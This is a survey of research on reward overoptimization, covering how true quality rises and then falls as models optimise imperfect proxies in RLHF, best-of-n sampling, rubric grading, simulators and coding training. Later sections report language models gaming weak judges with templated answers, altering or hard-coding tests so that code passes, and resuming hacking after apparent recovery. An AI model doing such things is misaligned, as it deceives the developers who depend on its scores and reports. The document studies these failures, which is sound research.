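There is also no obvious upper line to plot, because there is no separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues looked at two natural substitutes, the training loss and the model's accuracy at telling preferred answers from rejected ones. Neither was closely related to the win rate for models of a given size, so tracking them during training would not show where the win rate peaked.

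The paper gives a small example of how such training can go wrong. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain two contradictory comparisons, one ranking the first answer above the second and the other the reverse. The DPO loss is lowest when the model gives the first two answers equal probability, but the comparisons don't determine what that probability should be. A model that divides its answers evenly between the first two is optimal, and so is a model that always gives the third, which nobody has judged. The researchers saw the same drift toward unseen answers in a slightly larger toy problem, and real datasets leave far more answers unjudged.

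In this study, people made the comparisons used in training, and GPT-4 assessed the results. This avoids one artificial feature of the gold-model experiment, where the same model did both jobs, but some of the decline could reflect differences between GPT-4's judgments and those of the human labelers.

### How much a set of comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found that more data led to better gold scores and less overoptimization, but they had no simple formula for this. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. With *M* comparisons and a KL budget of *K*, the attainable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log *M* and *K*.

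The reasoning starts from a simple model in which the quality of each answer is a random draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best of *N* draws beats the average by about σ√(2 log *N*) when *N* is large. A KL budget of *K* allows roughly as much selection as choosing the best of *eᴷ* answers, so the gain can't exceed σ√(2*K*). The comparison data also limit the gain, because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers and the developer knows nothing about the quality of the others. If all the compared answers are relevant to the prompt, the gain can't exceed σ√(2 log(1 + 2*M*)).

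If σ is 1, the second limit is about 3.8 for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000, so five hundred times as much data raises it by only 37%. The formula also suggests that the KL budget should grow with log *M*. A larger budget can't raise the limit any further and risks overoptimization. But the formula describes the best result a developer could achieve, which levels off. An actual model might level off or get worse beyond that point, depending on the errors in its proxy.

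To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used them to select among as many as 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward reached at any number of samples. With the smallest proxy, the square root of log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with only 57% for a straight line in *M*.

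There is strong evidence that gains grow very slowly with data, but weaker evidence for the square root. For the smallest proxy, log *M* fit practically as well without the square root, explaining 99.0% of the variation. The square root had a statistically significant advantage for the two larger proxies when the labels were noise-free. The researchers also added data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. The smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of more comparisons from the benefit of more varied ones.

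The study helps address the worry about unrealistically clean labels. In one version, the researchers drew the labels at random, with the better answer more likely to win, which changed a third of them. The peaks still followed roughly the same pattern. However, the experiment gives better evidence of how high quality can get than of a later fall, because a curve still rising at 8,192 samples would also have a highest point. The researchers leave tests with human preferences and with actual training for future work.

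### Rubrics graded by a language model

A more recent kind of training replaces the reward model with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt. A language model checks the answer against each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models this way on medical and science questions. A cheap judge, GPT-4o mini, supplied the reward. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge cost about 20 times as much, so it was affordable only for occasional checks.

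In the medical run with an eight-billion-parameter model, both judges' scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score kept rising to 72%. By step 600, the gap had grown from 29 to 44 percentage points. These curves look very much like the teaching diagram and, unlike the plot from the summarization study, follow one model through training.

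The gold score in the science run followed the same general shape but fell much further. It peaked near step 200, then dropped about 22 points to around 46%. For each model size, the table compares the peak gold score with the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Model size | Medical peak | Medical, later average | Science peak | Science, later average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
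| 4 billion | 27.9% | 23.2% | 63.2% | 41.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 19.8% | 16.3% | 50.3% | 34.4% |

The subject mattered far more than model size. With the same training method and the same two judges, the medical scores fell by 3 to 5 points and the science scores by 16 to 22. The middle-sized model lost the most in both subjects, so there is no simple trend with size. Someone who had seen only the medical curve would have had little reason to expect such large losses in science.

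The models' answers suggest that they had learned to exploit the weaker judge. Late in training, the eight-billion-parameter model relied on templates full of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all of its science answers ran to the length limit. At step 600, the weaker judge accepted answers on 43% of all science criteria where the stronger judge rejected them, and it made the opposite error on only 0.1%.

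Yang and colleagues argue that a constant bias in either judge could not produce this pattern, since it would shift a whole curve up or down without bending it. That is correct, but a judge's bias may change as the answers change. If Claude underrated the templates that appeared late in training more than it underrated other answers, its score would fall by more than true quality did. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and that nearly every configuration was run only once. In one of the exceptions, two medical runs of the four-billion-parameter model with the same settings had later averages of 23.1% and 26.2%. That difference is about as large as the decline in the eight-billion-parameter medical run, so the exact size of a small fall means little.

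The defense that gives the paper its name randomly removes some criteria from the reward at each step, so a trick aimed at one criterion doesn't always raise the reward. For the largest model on science questions, removing about half the criteria reduced the fall after the peak from 21.5 points to 16.4. The peak stayed near step 200, so the safe amount of training barely changed.

### Where the single curve fits

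The single curve fits best when a language model writes answers whose quality varies by degrees, a fixed, imperfect proxy scores them, and researchers average the results over many prompts. In that setting, studies have found that quality rises and then falls when measured by human labelers, a larger reward model, GPT-4 or Claude, and under several quite different optimization methods. Wahi stresses that an imperfect proxy doesn't guarantee this shape, but a lecturer has good reason to draw it for ordinary RLHF with a fixed reward model.

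Where quality starts to fall, and how far it falls, are much less certain. When the check is another language model, it may make some of the same mistakes as the proxy. The measured peak would then come later than the real one, and the decline would look gentler than it was. The human-judged summarization study is less prone to this problem, but it covers only one task and an early reward model.

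The word "fixed" also matters, because developers can replace the proxy during training. Bai and colleagues retrained their reward models roughly every week on comparisons of answers from their latest chatbots. In a controlled test with datasets of equal size, crowdworkers clearly preferred the chatbot whose reward model had learned from this fresher mixture. Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing training into *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add β*d* log *k* to the final gold reward. Under their formula, the peak would move to *k* times its original distance. They assume that α and β stay the same from round to round, which they didn't test, and they expect the formula to fail if the rounds are too short. The single curve is therefore a reasonable picture of one round of training, but a developer who keeps collecting new comparisons may never reach its peak.

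## Which curve shapes theory allows

The experiments found a hump under fairly similar conditions. Mathematical models can vary those conditions more freely, and the shape of their curves depends on where the proxy's errors lie. Optimizing an imperfect proxy can raise the true reward indefinitely, lower it from the first step, or make it rise and fall more than once.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

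*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways in which a proxy and a goal diverge. The mildest is the regressional effect. Every score contains some error, so choosing the highest scores partly means choosing errors that happened to raise the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. A team that does this will probably improve, because height helps, but the tallest candidates won't be the best players.

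Extremal effects appear when optimization reaches a region where the relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. This can happen in two ways, which produce different curves. In one, the proxy is a simplification, such as a preference for longer answers, that worked well enough on the available examples. The mismatch then grows gradually, and the true reward curve could look much like the one in the teaching diagram.

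Alternatively, the relationship may change at a boundary, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, the goal equals the proxy plus one constant below the boundary and the proxy plus another constant above it. Suppose the constants are 0 and −5 and the boundary is at 10. As the proxy rises, the goal climbs to 10, drops abruptly to 5 and then climbs again. The drop can't be predicted from the curve before the boundary. *Embedded Agency* similarly argues that extremal effects are harder to anticipate than regressional ones because they involve a sharp change.

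Causal effects come from intervening on the measure or on something connected to it. A teacher who alters students' grades raises the measure without affecting what they learn, so the line for learning is flat. Adversarial effects involve another agent with its own goals. The usual example is a story from colonial India, where the British supposedly offered a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. The shape of the curve depends on what the other agent does and when, so there is little reason to expect it to be smooth.

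Gao and colleagues apply these categories to their own curves. They expect that extremal effects mainly caused the fall in gold reward, and that regressional effects explain why it grew more slowly than the proxy. Causal effects would look much like regressional ones in their data. They don't expect their results to include adversarial effects.

### Errors that slow progress without reversing it

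A proxy can give every answer the wrong score and still be safe to optimize, as long as it ranks the answers correctly. Wahi's constant bonus is the simplest case, but any distortion that preserves the order is also safe.

Random noise does more damage, because it changes the order. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy equal to the true reward *X* plus independent noise *Z*, both following bell curves. If an answer has proxy score *p*, its expected true reward is

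*E*[*X*] + (*p* − *E*[*X*] − *E*[*Z*]) × Var(*X*) / (Var(*X*) + Var(*Z*))

The fraction at the end is the share of the variation in proxy scores that comes from real differences in quality. Suppose *X* and *Z* both average zero. If they have equal variances, an answer that scores 4 has an expected true reward of 2. If the noise has nine times the variance, the expected true reward is only 0.4. But the fraction is always positive, so a higher proxy score still means a higher expected true reward. On the diagram, the true line would rise more slowly than the proxy line and never turn down. Since the gold reward turned down in their experiments, Gao and colleagues conclude that something other than this kind of noise contributed.

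If errors are independent of quality, a better answer is at least as likely as a worse one to reach any given score, with or without bell curves. Choosing high scorers therefore can't lower the average true reward below its starting level. Selection can lower it only if the errors favor bad answers.

The true reward can still fall for a while as the number of samples grows. Suppose quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a bug in the scorer adds an enormous bonus to a random 1% of answers. With 25 samples, usually none of the answers is bugged, and the top-scoring answer's quality averages about 1.5. With 230 samples, usually a few are bugged, one of them almost always scores highest, and average quality drops to about 0.8. With 1,000 samples, about ten are bugged, and the best of them averages about 1.5 again. With 10,000 samples, the average is about 2.5.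 A developer who stopped at the first peak would avoid the dip but miss the later gains.

The same buggy scorer produces a different curve under ideal training with a KL penalty. The policy with the best trade-off between proxy reward and KL divergence multiplies each answer's original probability by *e* raised to λ times its proxy score, then rescales so the probabilities add up to one. A larger λ means a weaker penalty. When the proxy is quality plus an independent error, this multiplier splits into a factor for quality and a factor for the error, and the error's factor doesn't affect average quality. So the true reward rises steadily as λ grows. A real training run may not find this policy, but the comparison shows that the curve's shape depends on the optimization method as well as the proxy.

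### Rare, enormous errors

The splitting argument fails if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that a KL penalty then gives little protection. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting model, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model.

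Suppose, for example, that the chance of a proxy reward above *t* is 1/*t*³. Rewards above 1,000 then occur once in a billion answers. A policy that raises their frequency to 1% and otherwise leaves the model unchanged increases the average proxy reward by at least 10, with a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. A policy that instead gets a reward above a million once in every 100,000 answers also gains at least 10, but its KL divergence is only about 0.0003 nats. If the true reward is not heavy-tailed, such a small change in the model can barely affect it, so the proxy curve rises steeply while the true reward curve stays close to its starting value.

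This proves that such policies exist, but training might not find them. With an ordinary KL penalty, Kwa and colleagues think proxy reward and KL divergence are more likely to both grow without limit, which leaves room for the true reward to improve. They are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence to a fixed value, where they expect the true reward to end up near its starting level.

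Heavy tails can also produce a hump that returns to the starting level. Suppose someone keeps only answers whose proxy score is above a cutoff, and the errors are independent of quality but have a much heavier tail. As the cutoff rises, the average quality of the remaining answers eventually returns to that of the original model. At moderate cutoffs, a high score usually indicates a good answer, but at extreme cutoffs it almost always indicates an extreme error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, similarly shows that when errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, higher scores among the top scores go with lower values of the goal.

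Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Scores for 16,000 passages written by a Llama chat model were roughly bell-shaped. The larger model's scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. A search for strings with unusually high scores found none that would make the exploit worthwhile. Using the best one 1% of the time would add over 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings, so a few very high-scoring ones could exist.

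If reward models usually have light tails, the humps in the gold-model experiment need another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors there depended on quality, though they also say OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails. In their example, quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The proxy scores very good and very bad answers perfectly but adds noise with standard deviation 2 to answers within one standard deviation of the mean. The noise averages zero at every level of quality, so the proxy would pass a check for bias.

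As the cutoff rises from just above 1 to 3.5, the average quality of the surviving answers falls from about 0.74 to about 0.31, because almost all the answers that remain are middling ones with lucky scores. Beyond that, the average slowly rises toward 1, rather than going to zero as Kwa and colleagues say, because the better middling answers need less luck to reach a very high score. The corrected curve therefore turns twice. Their main point still holds, since with independent light-tailed errors the average would grow without limit.

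### Where the errors lie

Wahi works through an example in which a model can give only five answers. The table lists how often the model gives each one, along with the true reward and two possible proxies.

| Answer | Starting frequency | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
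| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A is nearly right about the three common answers but badly overrates the two rare ones. Under best-of-n sampling, its average true reward follows the familiar hump. It starts at 0.31, peaks at 0.68 with eight samples, falls to 0.29 with a hundred, and approaches 0.10 as answer e is selected more and more often. Proxy B is right or nearly right about four of the five answers but overrates the most common one. Drawing just two samples lowers the true reward to 0.18, and further samples drive it toward zero, so even a little optimization against proxy B is harmful.

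Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, set out the possibilities more generally for best-of-n and similar selection methods. They replace each proxy score with its percentile among the model's answers, so that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and treat the true reward as a function of this percentile. They describe four regimes:

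- Steady improvement: the true reward rises throughout.
- Reward hacking: it rises, then falls.
- "Reward grokking": it falls, then recovers.
- Immediate decline: it falls throughout.

The abstract of the June 2025 version calls the rise and fall "an inevitable property" of a broad class of selection methods. The theorem in the paper is weaker. It shows that the average true reward changes direction at most once, which allows all four regimes. The assumptions about the method are fairly mild. For example, the chosen answers must shift consistently toward higher percentiles as the number of samples increases, which they do under best-of-n. The only assumptions about the true reward are that it is bounded, non-negative and not zero everywhere.

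That is too broad, as a simple example shows. Suppose the true reward is 1 for answers between the 40th and 60th proxy percentiles and for those in the top 1%, and 0 for all others. The best of *n* samples falls below percentile *u* with probability *uⁿ*, so the average true reward is

0.6ⁿ − 0.4ⁿ + 1 − 0.99ⁿ

The true reward is 0.21 for one sample, 0.22 for two, 0.093 for eight and 0.63 for a hundred, so the curve turns twice: it rises, falls and rises again. The first rise is tiny, but its size depends on where the middle band is. If the band runs from the 70th to the 90th percentile, the true reward rises from 0.21 to 0.47 at six samples, falls to 0.29 at 25, and rises to 0.63 at a hundred.

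The error is in the last step of the proof. Khalaf and colleagues write the slope of the curve as an average, over all percentiles, of the true reward multiplied by a weight. For best-of-*n*, the weight is 1/*n* + log *u*, which is negative at low percentiles and positive at high ones, so the product changes sign at most once. They cite a theorem by Karlin, under which the average can't change sign more often than the function being averaged. But the theorem applies only if that function stays fixed as *n* changes, and here the weight includes *n*.

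A narrower claim does hold for best-of-n. If the true reward has a single peak across proxy percentiles, rising up to some percentile and falling after it, then the average true reward cannot fall and then rise again as *n* grows. Subtracting any fixed level from the true reward gives a difference that changes sign at most twice, from negative to positive and back. This difference doesn't depend on *n*, so Karlin's theorem applies, and the average true reward can cross that level at most once on the way up and once on the way down. A single peak is a reasonable assumption for many ordinary scoring errors, such as favoring long answers, but it is less safe when the highest scores include both exploits and excellent answers.

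The paper's rule for telling the regimes apart can also give the wrong answer. It predicts hacking if the true reward rises at the lowest percentiles and falls at the highest. The slope at the top does determine what happens with very many samples, because the winner then nearly always comes from there, but the slope at the bottom doesn't determine what happens with the first few. Suppose the true reward climbs in a straight line from 0 at the lowest percentile to 1 at the 10th, then declines in a straight line back to 0 at the highest. The rule predicts a hump, but the average true reward falls from 0.50 with one sample to 0.37 with two and 0.28 with three. For a triangular reward like this one, a second sample raises the average only if the peak is above the 50th percentile.

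These details affect the choice of a safe number of samples. Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, uses a set of answers with known true rewards to find where the slope of the curve is zero. If the curve has only one peak, that is the best place to stop. In the two-band example, the slope is also zero near eight samples, the worst point on the curve, and the algorithm could return that point instead. Comparing the true reward at several sample sizes would catch the mistake.

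Khalaf and colleagues show that a small region of error can matter. In one experiment with 60,000 answers to a single prompt, they made the proxy identical to the true reward except among the top 5% of answers, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. With about 50 or more samples, a softened version of best-of-n, which sometimes picks an answer other than the top scorer, did about 10% better than the ordinary version. This makes sense, since a pool of 50 has about a 92% chance of containing an answer from the faulty region. Testing the proxy on typical answers would mostly miss the problem, because it affects only 5% of them.

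Changing the selection rule can also remove the decline. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) measures performance by how often the chosen answers win comparisons. Ordinary best-of-n is still vulnerable to reward hacking by this measure, but the paper gives a regularized version whose performance doesn't get worse as the number of samples grows. This version avoids answers that the original model was unlikely to give, because the proxy is more likely to be wrong about them.

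### Goals the proxy leaves out

Reward hacking can occur even if a proxy perfectly measures everything it includes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a designer who cares about several attributes of the world but rewards a system for only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so the system can keep improving the rewarded ones by taking resources from the others.

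Their example is a service that recommends content. Its designer cares equally about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but rewards only the first two. Users' limited attention keeps the sum of the squares of the four attributes to at most 100. Suppose the rewarded attributes both start at 1, the others both start at 7, and none can fall below zero. As attention shifts to the rewarded attributes, the total rises from 16 to 20, when all four are at 5, and then falls to about 14, when the neglected two reach zero. The curve has a single hump and ends below its starting point. Changing only the starting point can remove the hump. If all four attributes start at 5, the total falls immediately under the same proxy and resource limit.

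Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the damage can be unlimited: optimizing a fixed, incomplete proxy eventually pushes the designer's utility below any given level, under two conditions. The neglected attributes must be able to fall far enough, and no attribute can change without limit in either direction while overall utility stays at or above that level. Gao and colleagues note that some of the curves in this work look very similar to theirs. However, the theorem concerns where optimization ends and doesn't imply a smooth hump along the way. To prove that the second condition is necessary, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell construct a zigzag path on which utility repeatedly returns to at least a given level.

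Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, in theory, a designer who revises the proxy by changing the rewarded attributes at regular intervals can produce gains where a fixed proxy would produce losses.

### Turning corners

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains the rise and fall with geometry. It describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving later steps less weight. Plotted this way, all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. Each reward function corresponds to a direction, and a policy's expected reward depends on how far along that direction it lies.

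Training pushes the policy in the direction of the proxy. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the direction of the true reward, and the policy starts inside the solid, both rewards rise at first. Eventually the policy hits a face and slides along it in whichever direction still raises the proxy fastest. Moving in this new direction may lower the true reward. Because the path turns abruptly, an observer who sees the true reward rising steadily may get no sign that a face is near.

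A policy usually hits several faces on its way to the highest proxy reward, and the true reward can change direction at each one. Consider a single decision among five actions with proxy rewards of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and true rewards of −10, 10, 9, 1 and 2. The policy starts by choosing at random. Following the steepest path, it first eliminates the first action, which has the lowest true reward, and the average true reward rises from 2.4 to 3.9. It then eliminates the second and third actions, which have the highest true rewards, and the average falls to 1.7. Finally, it eliminates the fourth action, leaving only the fifth, and the average rises to 2.0. The geometric account explains why a hump is common but doesn't limit the curve to one hump.

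Karwowski and colleagues also measured how often the true reward falls in small simulated worlds, including grids, trees and randomly generated environments. They drew the true rewards at random and used proxies at various distances from them. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward at full optimization was below its earlier maximum, so declines were common but most cases had none. The percentage depends on their mix of worlds and proxies, so it isn't an estimate for language models. Their measure compares only the highest point with the last one, so it can't distinguish one hump from several.

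They also derived a rule for stopping early. Given an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, training stops as soon as any possible true reward within that limit could start to fall. In their experiments, this rule prevented every decline. It also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment, because the true reward would often have kept rising. If the real angle is larger than the designer assumed, the guarantee no longer holds.

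### Conditions and curves

| Condition | Method | Shape of the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy ranks every answer correctly | Best-of-n | Never declines |
| Independent noise, with bell curves for noise and quality | Choosing higher scores | Rises more slowly than the proxy |
| Large independent bonus for a random 1% of answers | Best-of-n | Rises, dips and recovers |
| The same bonus | Ideal policy with a KL penalty | Rises throughout |
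| Independent errors with a much heavier tail than quality | Raising a cutoff | Returns to its starting level |
| Heavy-tailed proxy reward, light-tailed true reward | Some policies with very small KL divergence | Stays near its starting level as the proxy soars |
| Proxy overrates the most common bad answer | Best-of-n | Can decline immediately |
| True reward has a single peak across proxy percentiles | Best-of-n | Turns at most once |
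| True reward is high in two separate bands of percentiles | Best-of-n | Can turn twice |
| Proxy omits goals that compete for the same resources | Any method that fully optimizes the proxy | Can end far below its start, with or without an initial rise |
| Proxy and true reward less than 90 degrees apart, with a start inside the solid | Steepest ascent | Rises at first, then may turn at each new face |

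## Training runs in simulated environments and coding tasks

Theory allows many curves, and researchers can see which of them appear in practice by training a system on a flawed reward. In simulators and coding tasks, they can usually compute the true reward directly, either because they defined it themselves or because they have a fuller set of tests. This avoids some of the doubts about using one language model to judge another.

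*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) is an early systematic study of this kind. It defines nine flawed rewards for four simulators, which cover highway traffic, the response to a COVID outbreak, the Atari game Riverraid and insulin treatment for diabetes. Some proxies gave the right factors the wrong weights, some replaced the goal with a related quantity, and one measured only part of the road. The table shows how the true reward changed as larger neural networks were trained.

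| Simulator | Flaw in the proxy | True reward in larger networks |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | No decline |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Sudden drop |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Sudden drop |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Sudden drop |
| COVID | Penalizes harm to health too little | No decline |
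| COVID | Ignores political cost | Sudden drop |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No decline |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No decline |
| Diabetes | Rewards low medical risk instead of low cost | Decline without a sudden drop |

Five of the nine proxies lowered the true reward, four of them through a phase transition. The remaining four proxies caused no decline. Because the researchers chose the flaws, these proportions are weak evidence of how common reward hacking is in general, but they do count against the belief that every flawed proxy produces the same curve.

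### The highway merge

In one traffic simulation, as in the earlier example of blocked on-ramps, the designer wants short commutes but rewards average speed. A trained policy controls a few automated cars, and the rest drive as people would. Smaller networks learn to merge from the ramp, which slows highway traffic slightly, while larger networks stop the automated cars on the ramp.

A hypothetical example shows how average speed can improve while average journey time gets worse. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway, one is on the ramp, and each has a kilometer to travel. If the ramp car merges, everyone drives at 20 meters per second and arrives in 50 seconds. If it stays on the ramp, the others drive at 25 meters per second and arrive in 40 seconds. The average speed rises from 20 to 23.8 meters per second, even counting the stopped car as zero. But if the stopped car takes ten minutes to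 complete its journey, the average journey time rises from 50 seconds to about 67. A longer wait would raise the average journey time further without lowering the average speed below 23.8.

Few behaviors fall between merging and blocking the ramp, which probably helps explain why the true reward dropped suddenly. A developer who extrapolated from the smaller networks would have expected the larger ones to merge too.

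### Size on the horizontal axis

The horizontal axis in most of these plots is the number of parameters, which Pan and colleagues varied by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. Each point is a separately trained agent, so the phase transitions are differences between smaller and larger networks, not changes in a single agent during training.

One Riverraid experiment plotted rewards against training steps, and the result looks like the teaching diagram. The proxy penalized jerky movement too little. The proxy and true rewards rose together at first, then the true reward fell as the proxy kept rising. The same flaw appears to have caused no decline when the researchers varied network size, so a proxy that seems safe on one axis may not be safe on another.

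Two other experiments did not produce the diagram's rising proxy line. When the researchers gave the automated cars finer control over their acceleration, the proxy reward stayed roughly constant while the true reward fell. More testing for infection in the COVID simulator had a similar but smaller effect. Someone watching only the proxy would have seen almost no change in either case.

At least one of the four proxies without a decline still led to reward hacking by most definitions. With the shooting penalty in Riverraid, larger networks shot less but flew better, survived longer and scored more points, so the proxy and the true reward largely agreed. But some agents exploited a bug that held the plane at the start of the level while the game clock ran on.

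The diabetes result is debatable for the opposite reason. Larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, and the researchers took the expected cost of treatment as the true reward. They priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so the treatment costs more overall only if it uses over 4,200 extra units for each visit it prevents. Many doctors would still prefer the safer treatment, which makes this a much less clear failure than the blocked ramp.

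Checking beforehand that a proxy correlates with the true reward would not have prevented most of these failures, because the correlation was usually positive even in trained agents that hacked the reward. Pan and colleagues also tested whether software could detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted one. None of the three detectors they report was reliable. One did well on the COVID policies, so some warning may be available, but each did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one of five tasks.

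### Hacking that fades and returns

Coding studies from 2026 follow language models step by step through training, so they can show when hacking starts. *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) trained two small models on programming problems from LeetCode. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and 3 more if it passed all the tests. The models could alter the tests but were never prompted to.

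In roughly the first ten training steps, the models altered the tests in many of their attempts. Most of these attempts failed because the model's own program couldn't pass the altered tests. From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems honestly, with little success. Then they went back to altering the tests, this time successfully, and this hacking dominated the rest of training. The pattern was the same across five random seeds for each of two models, one with about three billion parameters and the other with four billion.

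A developer who checked one of these runs at step 20 might have concluded that training had fixed the problem. The single-curve diagram can't show this because it doesn't distinguish failed attempts at hacking from honest work.

Wu and Tang attribute the return of hacking to a shortage of honest reward. The reason is easy to see from the training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model makes 16 attempts at a problem. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then makes above-average attempts more likely and below-average attempts less likely. If all 16 earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them.

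Suppose one attempt hacks the tests and earns 3.5 points, while the other 15 compile but fail and earn 0.5 each. The hack's score is about 3.9 standard deviations above the average. If eight of the other attempts had been correct solutions, the hack would still have earned 3.5 points, but its score would be only about 0.9 standard deviations above the average, and training would reinforce each correct solution just as strongly. Hacking can therefore become dominant without scoring higher than honest solutions, as long as it succeeds on problems where honest attempts fail.

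Two experiments support this explanation. When Wu and Tang replaced the medium and hard problems with easy and medium ones, the four-billion-parameter model kept solving them honestly. The other model, which solved fewer problems, still returned to hacking. In the second experiment, the researchers limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each training step. Lowering the limit from 50 to 10 out of 256 attempts shortened the honest period before hacking returned in both models.

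Wu and Tang also suggest that the models learned what a passing answer looks like during the period of honest work, and that this made their later hacks more effective. That is possible, but neither experiment tests it. The models might instead have found a working hack by chance, and training then reinforced it.

By the end of training, the larger of the two models hacked in 99.9% of its attempts. When it no longer had access to the tests, it solved 1.2% of the LeetCode problems, compared with 15.2% for a copy trained without that access. On HumanEval, another set of coding problems, the gap was proportionally much smaller, at 57.3% against 68.2%. How far the true reward drops depends heavily on which problems are used to measure it.

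### A coding run with one peak

Other coding results look more like the teaching diagram. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) rewarded a 14-billion-parameter model for the share of an incomplete set of tests it passed. This was the proxy score, and the complete set provided the gold score. The gold score peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12, while the proxy score climbed to 0.86.

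The decline began well before hacking was common. In the study, hacking counts as sustained once at least a quarter of the attempts involve hacking in two consecutive checks, which didn't happen until about step 164. Before that, the model was increasingly writing programs that passed the incomplete tests but only some of the complete ones. So the downward slope includes two changes, a drift toward narrower solutions and then a turn to outright hacking. Someone who saw only the curve would have no reason to separate these changes, although they might need different remedies.

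The effect of further training also depended on the model's history. Beigi and colleagues copied the model at about step 180, when it was hacking in 40% of attempts, and trained the copy on the gold reward. The rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%. After 80 steps on the gold reward, they restored the flawed one, and hacking climbed back to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. A model that rarely hacks may therefore be much closer to a collapse than its current behavior suggests. A diagram whose horizontal axis only counts steps can't show this.

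The model's answers to questions about hacked solutions gave some warning of sustained hacking, but the reward did not. The researchers repeatedly asked the model whether each of a fixed set of hacked solutions solved the task, whether a limited test would accept it, and why. Its ability to answer all three questions crossed their chosen threshold about 40 steps before sustained hacking began. They call the threshold descriptive and report that nearby values gave the same order of events.

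Larger models hacked more in this setting. The final hacking rate was 8% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48% for one with 7 billion and 65% for one with 14 billion. Beigi and colleagues describe this as threshold-like, but three sizes are too few to tell a threshold from a steep, steady increase. Size isn't the only influence. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models of similar size received the same training and then attempted a separate set of coding problems. The hacking rate rose from 3% to 38% in Qwen2.5-7B, but reached only 17% in Qwen3-8B.

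### Predicting when hacking takes over

Stopping training in time would be much easier if developers could predict the step at which hacking takes over. To study this, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs in *SimHack*. The runs used models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters and followed 33 recipes. Each recipe combines a starting model, a set of problems in a certain order, and settings such as the learning rate. The researchers recorded each run's hacking onset, the first step at which at least half of the sampled attempts hack.

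How often a model hacked before training didn't determine when it reached onset. Some models that hacked more at the start took substantially longer to reach onset than models that hacked less. In one set of runs, incorrect programs that happened to pass the visible examples were fairly common at first, but training amplified a much rarer behavior, hard-coding answers to match those examples.

Changing the training recipe to make more attempts at each problem could also make hacking begin earlier. Deng and colleagues plausibly attribute this to the model's greater chance of stumbling on a rare hack. For example, if one attempt in a thousand is a hack, a step with 16 problems and 16 attempts at each has about a 23% chance of including at least one hack. With 64 attempts at each problem, the chance is about 64%.

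Hacking also began earlier when training started with easy problems, a common practice, than under many alternatives. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems until late in training, when few correct solutions are available to compete with hacks. Their explanation fits well with Wu and Tang's account of scarce honest reward.

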